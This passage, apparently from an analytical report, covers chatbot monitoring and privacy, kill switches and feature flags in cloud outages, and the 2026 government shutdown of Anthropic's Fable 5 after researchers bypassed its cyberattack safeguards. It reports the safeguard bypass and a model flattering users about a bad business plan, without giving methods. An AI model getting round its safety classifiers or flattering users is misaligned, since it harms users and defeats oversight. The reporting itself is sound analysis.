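How intrusive this is depends on what the software looks for. OpenAI's goblin count needed only the model's own words and the personality setting, which would reveal little about a person. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI did a far more personal analysis of a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, which would be about 560,000 people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had lacked this evidence of harm in April 2025. To get it, the company had to use software to guess at the mental health of everyone in the sample, most of whom presumably hadn't expected that.

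If the company keeps only the total, it can discard its guess about each person, but attaching the result to an account creates a record of suspected illness. The privacy risk of summaries is somewhere in between. "Users are asking for help with spreadsheets" identifies nobody, but a summary of a rare problem at a small company might identify someone. A sensible rule would be to show staff a summary only when it covers many people.

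Automated reading is easier if the vendor stores conversations, but business customers often object to that. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models, even for companies that had arranged for it to keep nothing. The purpose was to detect misuse, which can be visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes safeguards that would also suit debugging. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small approved group can review conversations flagged by software, and a log they can't alter records each review.

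Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic dropped its data retention rule in September after companies said it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. By then, OpenAI had announced a system meant to monitor for safety without keeping customers' prompts. Anthropic's rule may also have weakened independent testing, another source of evidence about model quality. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some testers withheld their private test questions from Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored them.

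### Testing the live system

The least intrusive remedy is for the vendor to send its own test questions to the servers that customers use. These tests contain no user data, so the vendor can run them as often as it likes and keep the results forever. But averaging the results hides small faults, just as it hides crashes that affect only some phones.

Suppose Claude normally fails 10 percent of a set of test questions, but fails 30 percent when requests go to the wrong server. When 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate is 10.16 percent. By the formula used earlier for crash rates, detecting that increase from 10 percent would take about 556,000 questions before the change and the same number after it. When 16 percent are misrouted, the failure rate is 13.2 percent, and about 1,600 questions before and after are enough. This may partly explain why a bug that began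 on August 5 became obvious only at the end of the month.

But if the vendor labels each result with the type of server that answered, it can compare the two types directly, and about 60 questions on each would reveal the fault. The label describes the vendor's equipment and contains no information about users. Much of the information Anthropic lacked in August 2025 was of this sort, and it could have collected it without reading any conversations.

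Small test sets can also cause false alarms. In the same Hacker News discussion as Thariq's post, a co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, criticized an outside test of Claude Code that seemed to run just 50 tasks once a day. If Claude usually solves 60 percent of them, chance alone would typically move the daily score by about seven percentage points. The co-author suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results.

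Live tests catch only problems that arise under conditions someone thought to include. To find the lost-reasoning bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns. To find the flattery, a test would have had to present a bad business plan and check whether the model called it bad. Such a test needs no user data either, and OpenAI could have run it before the release.

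## Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025: a missing switch and a faulty one

Engineers usually know within minutes when a cloud network fails, whereas a chatbot can give worse answers for weeks before anyone is sure of it. Google Cloud and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, both had worldwide outages in 2025. Google had released new code without a feature flag to turn it on gradually. One of Cloudflare's two outages began when its staff used a kill switch.

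### Google Cloud: an emergency button but no flag

Requests to Google Cloud services pass through a program named Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much it can use. Google runs the program separately in each region, where it reads its rules from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies any change to the rules to every region within seconds.

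On May 29, 2025, Google added code for some extra quota checks and released it one region at a time. The new code ran only if a certain kind of policy was in the database, and no region had one yet, so the staged rollout finished without testing it. Google's incident report, which one of its customers reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains what happened two weeks later:

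1. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy record with blank fields entered the database.
2. Google's systems copied the record to every region within seconds.
3. The new code tried to use a value that wasn't there. It had no instructions for handling that error, so Service Control crashed.
4. Each copy restarted and crashed again.

The new code did come with a "red button", an emergency control that could turn off that part of the program. Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The button was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region by 40. Google therefore spent about 30 minutes preparing and delivering a switch it had already built.

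Smaller regions recovered first. Google's first summary, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), shows that all regions outside Iowa had recovered about two hours after the outage began. Service Control took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover in Iowa, one of Google's larger regions, because so many copies of it restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed to read.

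The usual way to prevent this is randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before trying again, and waits longer after each failure. If 10,000 programs restart and need to read a database, spreading their reads randomly over 100 seconds reduces the load from 10,000 requests in one second to about 100 a second. Service Control had no such delay, so engineers had to limit the restarts themselves and send some of the traffic to other databases.

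Outside engineers wondered why Google had a red button but no flag. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a post on a software-failure blog, points out that red buttons are usually built on top of feature flags. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suspects that Google's safety plan was to use the button to turn off the new code if it broke. But a kill switch limits damage only after a failure has begun, whereas a flag that starts "off" limits how many regions can fail at all.

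Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault in testing, though only if someone had tested the code with a policy that triggered it. If Google had turned the flag on region by region and finished before the blank record arrived, every region would still have crashed. Copying the record to regions gradually would have helped even then, and Google promised to do this with data it copies worldwide. It also promised to put changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to let Service Control keep working when one of its checks fails.

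### Cloudflare: a data file too big to load

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file listing the traits to consider, such as details of how a request is made. Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

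On November 18, 2025, at 11:05 Universal Time, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The company's chief executive explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) that the database then began listing traits more than once. The model normally used about 60 traits, and the software had reserved memory for 200. When a file arrived with more than 200, the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

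The outage affected OpenAI, Anthropic and the social network X, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025). A chatbot's model can still work during such an outage, but people can't reach it if their requests have to pass through Cloudflare.

An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but finding the cause took about two hours. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so it sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time.

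By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new versions, and by 14:30 they had sent an earlier one to the whole network and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06. Prince says the majority of Cloudflare's core traffic was affected but doesn't give a percentage. Main traffic was down for about three hours by his timeline, although a later company post gives two hours and ten minutes.

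Cloudflare's monitoring also slowed the network. When a program crashed, debugging tools automatically added details to the error report, and there were so many crashes that this used a lot of the servers' computing power. Telemetry that uses little computing power on a normal day can therefore make an outage worse. A program can avoid this by sending full details of the first few crashes and only counting the rest.

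Cloudflare promised to stop error reports from overwhelming its servers, check its own data files as strictly as customers' files, and add more global kill switches. With a switch for the bot detector, engineers could have restored traffic once they knew the detector was failing, before they worked out why its file was too big.

### Cloudflare: the kill switch that caused an outage

Seventeen days later, on December 5, a kill switch took down part of Cloudflare's network. The company was trying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall needed to inspect larger requests, so engineers began a gradual release that raised the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

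An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch. The switch used a different delivery system, which sent changes to every server within seconds.

Cloudflare's firewall compares each request with a list of rules, and each rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The testing tool used the action "execute", which runs a second list of rules. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers had used the kill switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. In simplified form, the code worked like this:

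```python
if not rule.killed:
    rule.result = run(rule)

if rule.action == "execute":
    save(rule.result.details)   # crashes if the rule never ran
```

The kill switch correctly skipped the rule. Later code tried to read a result for every "execute" rule and crashed when there was none. This bug had been in the software for years without causing trouble.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automatic alerts arrived at 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change by 09:12. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. All of them used an older version of its software with its standard firewall rules.

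The engineers had followed Cloudflare's written procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the incident as an example of a safety system causing the kind of failure it exists to prevent. A successful emergency shutdown shows only that the switch works on the kind of rule it turned off. Cloudflare's account names four actions, so testing the switch once on each would have taken only four tests.

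Cloudflare was already replacing the older software with a version in Rust, a programming language that prevents many such mistakes. The new version didn't have the December bug, but it crashed in November, while the old one kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Finishing the replacement sooner would have prevented the December outage but made the November one worse.

### When turning it off doesn't repair the damage

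A kill switch can stop a fault without undoing what the fault has already done. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but some of the computers it had crashed were still offline days later.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks on its customers' computers. The update was a settings file for collecting telemetry about possible new attack methods. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the company's checking software let a faulty file through. When Falcon loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed.

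CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered settings files of this kind. The company has since promised to release them in stages too and to give customers more control over when they arrive.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* told customers that machines starting up after the withdrawal would be safe. But the update had put more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Such a computer may crash before it can download the corrected file, like the app in Uber's example that crashes at every launch. Customers got many machines working within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Channel File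 291 Incident* (2024) reports that it took until July 29, ten days later, for about 99 percent of them to be back online.

Cloudflare had a smaller case of lasting damage on February 20, 2026. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their internet addresses to other networks so traffic can reach them. A new cleanup program was supposed to remove only the addresses that customers had asked to delete. Instead, it sent a request with a blank value, which the server treated as a request for every address (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The program then began deleting them all.

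An engineer stopped the program 50 minutes after it began. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the service's total. Some customers could restore theirs from Cloudflare's website, but about 300 blocks had also lost other settings, and the last of these came back more than four hours after the engineer stopped the program. Cloudflare hadn't finished building a way to return quickly to a saved copy of all these settings.

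The cleanup program was part of the repairs Cloudflare had promised after its 2025 outages. It replaced a manual process the company considered risky.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show that an old flag can be dangerous if the code behind it is still installed. The trading firm wanted to join a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, and its developers reused a flag that had once turned on a feature named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

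Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, developers moved the code that counted the shares, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. Without the count, it could not detect when an order was complete.

Knight planned to replace the old Power Peg code on all eight of its order-sending servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the flag turned on the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues give a lower figure of nearly $400 million.

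Knight's attempted rollback made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which still had Power Peg on them. Orders continued to arrive with the flag set to "yes", so those servers began running Power Peg too. Returning to the old code would have been safe only if Knight had also turned off the flag. Knight had no procedure for shutting down the order-sending system when it malfunctioned, and its engineers tried to find the cause while the system kept trading.

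Better monitoring after the market opened could have saved only a couple of minutes, but the SEC found an earlier warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the entire loss using data it had already collected.

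### How old flags build up

Most companies don't publish how many old flags their software contains, but the flags can be counted in two large open-source projects, Kubernetes and GitLab. Kubernetes runs programs across groups of computers, and GitLab is a platform for software developers. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) examined the history of both projects, which intend to remove each flag once its feature is stable.

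| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags remaining in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Flags older than any the project had removed | 8 | 25 |

Both projects remove most of their flags, but not as fast as they add them. One Kubernetes flag has guarded an experimental feature since 2019. The figures come from only two projects, and the counts of additions and removals are partly inflated because reorganizing files sometimes made existing flags look new.

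Each on/off flag doubles the number of possible combinations. With 155 flags there are 2¹⁵⁵, or about 4.6 × 10⁴⁶, so no project can test them all. Tërnava didn't measure how much of the code behind these flags is tested.

Testing every pair of flags is much easier. A set of 155 flags has 11,935 pairs, each with four combinations of on and off. Each test run sets all the flags, so it covers one combination for every pair, and as few as 11 well-chosen runs can cover all four. Such tests would miss a fault that needs three particular settings, and they work only if they run the code behind each flag. Cloudflare's December bug needed only two conditions in the older software, an active kill switch and an "execute" rule.

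Age alone doesn't make a flag dangerous. Google's faulty code was two weeks old, and a kill switch may need to stay in place for as long as the feature it controls. The remedy for temporary flags is to delete them together with the unused code, while permanent switches need regular tests.

### Releasing settings as carefully as code

Google, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike all released new code in stages, but sent certain data or settings to everyone at once. They did this because a security company wants to block a new attack quickly, and a customer who lowers a quota expects the change to apply everywhere. But a program's behavior depends on its settings as much as on its code, so a bad setting can crash it just as bad code can.

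Feature flags need the same care. On May 19, 2025, a settings change at Google mistakenly turned off a flag that controlled how virtual machines reported their condition. Safety checks that should have forced a gradual rollout didn't run. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) shows that monitoring alerted engineers after 45 minutes. The rollback took only 26 minutes, but they began it more than six hours after the alert.

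Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that releases settings gradually, monitors the results and reverses a change if something goes wrong. The company reported in *Code Orange* (May 2026) that it had finished the work that would have prevented both 2025 outages. Settings for products that handle customer traffic now usually go out in stages. Some updates reach customers on free plans first, so those customers take on more of the risk.

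Applying a kill switch in stages delays its full effect, but even a short first stage can be enough to reveal a fault. If Cloudflare had applied the December switch to 1 percent of its servers and waited five minutes, the fault would have affected about 0.28 percent of requests instead of 28 percent, assuming traffic was spread evenly. A failure that severe would have been easy to detect. The switch was turning off a harmless testing tool, so the wait would have done no damage. If a feature is deleting people's files, five more minutes could do serious harm, and the vendor might reasonably skip the first stage for a switch it has already tested.

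### Keeping the controls working during an outage

A vendor also has to be able to reach its switches when the product is failing. In November, customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's settings website couldn't make changes there, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had stopped working. During both 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems also kept some of its own staff from the tools they needed (Cloudflare, 2026).

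Google had a similar problem in June. The outage took down the system Google used to tell customers about outages, so it didn't post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Cloudflare has set up backup staff access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 people practiced using it on April 7, 2026. The drill matters because an emergency login that nobody uses can stop working unnoticed. Backup access also gives attackers another way in, so Cloudflare has to protect it as carefully as the normal route.

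Software on a customer's computer needs a way to recover when it can't contact the vendor. The program could count its failed starts and, after three crashes in a row, for example, go back to its previous settings. It would need no instruction from the vendor and would send no telemetry. This only works if the recovery code runs before the code that crashes.

### What to do when a check fails

Designers also have to decide what happens to users when a safety check breaks. A system that fails open lets requests through without the check, and one that fails closed refuses them. Cloudflare now prefers a third option where possible, which it calls failing stale: the system keeps using the last settings that worked. For its bot detector, the choices look like this:

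| If the new file is faulty | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fail stale | The detector uses the previous file | It may miss the newest bots |
| Fail open | Requests go through without a bot check | More bots reach the website |
| Fail closed | Cloudflare refuses the requests | Nobody can reach the website |

Cloudflare plans to use the old file, or to fail open if there isn't one. Letting in some bots for an hour is usually better than taking a website offline.

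Failing open works only if the replacement value lets people through. During the November outage, Cloudflare's older software didn't crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, which meant "probably a bot". Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away real people. A separate value for "unknown" would have let each website decide what to do.

The right choice can differ even within one program. If Google's quota check fails, letting requests through may allow some customers to briefly exceed their quotas, but doing the same when the permission check fails could give strangers access to private data. Google's plan to separate the parts of Service Control should make it easier to fail open on quotas and closed on permissions.

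AI companies face this choice with safety filters. On February 27, 2026, a settings change overloaded the filter that Google uses for all its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud (2026), business customers got errors for nearly two hours, which suggests that the system failed closed. Google restored the earlier settings and promised mandatory checks during future rollouts. Eight months earlier, it had promised to spread global data changes more gradually.

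Failing open would have kept Gemini available, but without protection against dangerous requests. Google could make failing closed less disruptive by keeping a simpler filter in reserve. It might refuse more harmless questions than the usual filter, but most customers would still get answers while engineers repaired the fault.

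## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments sometimes force a vendor to switch off a product that the vendor believes is working properly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

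### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday, June 9. Both used the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations to defend computer systems.

On Thursday night, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies contacted officials too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That account, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and the copy of Amazon's public notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) together give the timeline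 for the next day:

| Friday, June 12 (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials phoned and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the export-control letter |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access |
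| About 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable |

A source at Anthropic described the 90-minute deadline. A customer's lawsuit alleges that the order itself set that deadline, with civil and criminal penalties for missing it, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. By either account, Fable was off within five hours of the letter, including any time Anthropic spent deciding how to comply.

Anthropic needed other companies to switch the models off on their clouds. Amazon's notice covered "all users in all regions". Channy (2026) had announced on Amazon's blog at launch that Amazon's Bedrock service offered Fable from Virginia and Stockholm, so a letter from Washington also ended a service hosted in Sweden. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot also lost Fable, and that sessions in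 progress began to fail. Anthropic's other models kept running.

### The dispute over the risk

The letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly made the government's case, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He compared what the bypass had unlocked to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and pausing access. An official added that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

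Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It also argued that no vendor can build perfect safeguards, so recalling a model over every narrow bypass would stop all new releases.

Anthropic's later tests support its first point. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models tested, including the older Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

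### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license, effective immediately. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited one of its own regulations, which allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

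The law firm Steptoe explains that under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't cover lawful permanent residents, but it did cover many of Anthropic's employees.

It is less clear whether someone who uses a chatbot receives any technology. They get answers but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

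Commerce could answer that access to a model can give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a huge number of the original model's answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this would succeed. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, because some answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. But that would justify blocking those answers more easily than blocking every foreign user.

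The order also applied worldwide, although the regulation it was based on concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown calls such a requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce to ask what evidence it had relied on, what would persuade it to restore access, who would decide, and whether it had tested other models against the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, testified that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. He also denied that a phone call was the basis for the order and said the government makes its own assessments of models, according to S&P Global (2026).

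### How access returned

The Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return first. On June 26, Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

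Fable 5 stayed off until Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter ending the requirement. Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide the next day. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a developer confirmed that it was working on Amazon's cloud the same day.

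Fable came back with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, users see a notice, and Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

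Anthropic announced no new identity or location checks for Fable's return. Some users had expected them because the company changed its privacy policy on June 8 to allow requests for government ID in certain circumstances. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* traces that plan to an effort to keep children off Claude, which Anthropic announced the previous December. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the change had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. After Commerce dropped the license requirement, Anthropic no longer had a legal reason to find out its users' nationalities.

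### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The comparison below is an inference from that statement and from how such checks work.

Anthropic already stored Fable users' conversations for 30 days, but a conversation doesn't establish someone's citizenship, however long the company keeps it.

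An internet address shows roughly where someone is, and Anthropic receives one with every request. Suppose a model has a million users, 400,000 of them in the United States. Of these, 28,000 are foreign nationals without permanent residence. Of the 600,000 users abroad, 6,000 are American. The order then covers 622,000 people and leaves 378,000 free to use the model. With these invented numbers, the vendor's choices are:

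| Method | Covered people who keep access | Other people who lose access | What the vendor must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | 0 | 378,000 | Nothing about its users |
| Block addresses outside the US | 28,000 | 6,000 | Rough location |
| Check documents perfectly | 0 | 0, once everyone eligible has passed | Citizenship or residence status |

Blocking by address would be much less disruptive and would still stop about 95 percent of the people the order covers. But under the government's reading of the law, the other 28,000 would each receive an unlicensed export. People abroad could also use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in the United States. A company facing criminal penalties would be unlikely to accept those risks.

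Checking documents would have taken longer than one evening, and an ordinary ID might not have been enough. Gizmodo points out that most states' driver's licenses don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. Anthropic would have needed to see a passport or proof of permanent residence.

The loss of privacy would also fall on the 378,000 people whom the order didn't target. They would have to upload ID documents to regain access, while foreign nationals would stay blocked whatever they uploaded. According to Techzine, Anthropic's ID policy lets it keep a scan of the document, a photo or video of the user and a template of their face, depending on the method. Anthropic could collect less by having an outside company check the document and report only whether the person was eligible, but that company would still see everything the user submitted.

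Business accounts are harder to sort because Anthropic may know which company is the customer but not which employee is typing. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose and an Anthropic customer, has software developers who include Canadians working from Canada. Anthropic could not have learned about them from the company's billing address. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to consider whether they needed controls to assess the nationality of the people using their AI tools. An employer that assessed nationality would collect more data about its staff to keep a vendor's model available.

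A vendor can therefore target a shutdown only by what it knows about its users. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick stopped sorting people by nationality and instead named organizations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic presumably knew which accounts belonged to those organizations, so it could restore their access without asking users to prove their nationality.

Commerce might have set a workable limit on the first day by naming countries. Anthropic was already blocking access from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, and the regulation Commerce cited is about such countries. A hostile intelligence service can get around a location block, but it could probably also get around a document check by using a stolen identity or an American front company.

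Anthropic's eventual fix narrowed the restriction by type of request instead of by user, with a new classifier that limits what anyone can ask Fable to do. The classifier doesn't require data on users' nationality, but it has to examine every request, and its mistakes inconvenience people doing ordinary programming.

### Was it proportionate?

The government's case is stronger given what officials didn't know on June 12. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. Amazon's researchers got around part of those safeguards within two days of the launch. Nobody could rule out a more serious bypass, and Anthropic itself expects someone to find one eventually. A successful attack on a bank or a power grid would have been irreversible, so officials had reason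 to prefer a suspension they could later lift.

But the published evidence favors Anthropic on the bypass that Amazon reported. Attackers could get the same help from other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic could not shut off. Anthropic says that researchers at Commerce's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

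The shutdown also cut off access for people working on defense. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access. Rozenshtein warns that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic might have met the immediate concern by temporarily blocking all cybersecurity requests to Fable and leaving it available for everything else. Its classifiers already blocked many harmless requests as a precaution, and Anthropic could have made them stricter. Blocking only cybersecurity requests wouldn't have satisfied an order that covered every use by a foreign national, so this option would have had to come up in the talks earlier on Friday.

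### A switch that works can be easy to order

The shutdown was a technical success. In one evening, Anthropic and its partners withdrew the two models from several companies' clouds and left other models running. They needed no telemetry from users' computers because the models ran on servers.

The political process was much less careful. Commerce imposed the order without publishing its evidence or the conditions for lifting it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety and exposed a "total lack of rules" for turning off a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says private, one-off orders keep the public from understanding the threat. They also leave the motive unclear. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and some observers suspected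 the government was singling the company out.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards, and members of Congress have since cited the episode in bills. A law could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after, say, seven days unless officials showed their evidence to a judge. Secret evidence would make that review harder, but judges can examine it in private.

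Unless such rules exist, the government can influence companies without issuing another order. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary system for reviewing new models. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

### Depending on one hosted model

Legion sued the government on June 23, a week before the order ended. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion's complaint called Fable "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion also described the harm as "existential", which is hard to accept in full because Fable had been available for only three days and Legion's developers, including the Canadians, could still use Opus 4.8. Legion's better argument was that AI moves so quickly that a company can't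 catch up after a suspension. The same order would do much more damage to customers who had built their products around a model for two years.

The useful backup was a different model, because neither another company's cloud nor a server in Stockholm protected customers from the shutdown. A company whose software reads the model's name from a feature flag could have moved its users to Opus 4.8 within minutes. Instructions written for one model may work less well on another, so the company would need to test the backup beforehand.

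Switching to an older Claude model would not help if the government restricted all of Anthropic's models. A rival American model would avoid that problem but still be subject to the same government. Kohli makes this point about Indian businesses in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (2026) and argues that countries need their own AI. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might turn to homegrown models, but that Europe had "no real answer". In its prospectus that fall, Anthropic told investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

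A customer can avoid a remote shutdown by downloading an openly released model and running it on its own computers. The customer then has to provide the hardware, do much of the work of preventing misuse, and decide whether to turn the model off if someone finds a serious danger in it.

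## Military customers: what Anthropic and Microsoft could switch off

Armed forces have more reason than most customers to avoid software that a vendor can switch off, because losing it during an operation could get people killed. In early 2026, the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because officials feared the company could disable Claude in the middle of a battle. Court records show that Anthropic couldn't disable it, because the military ran Claude on isolated networks. In September 2025, Microsoft switched off cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit. It could do this because the services ran on Microsoft's own servers.

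### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security. Its terms of use allowed some activities forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

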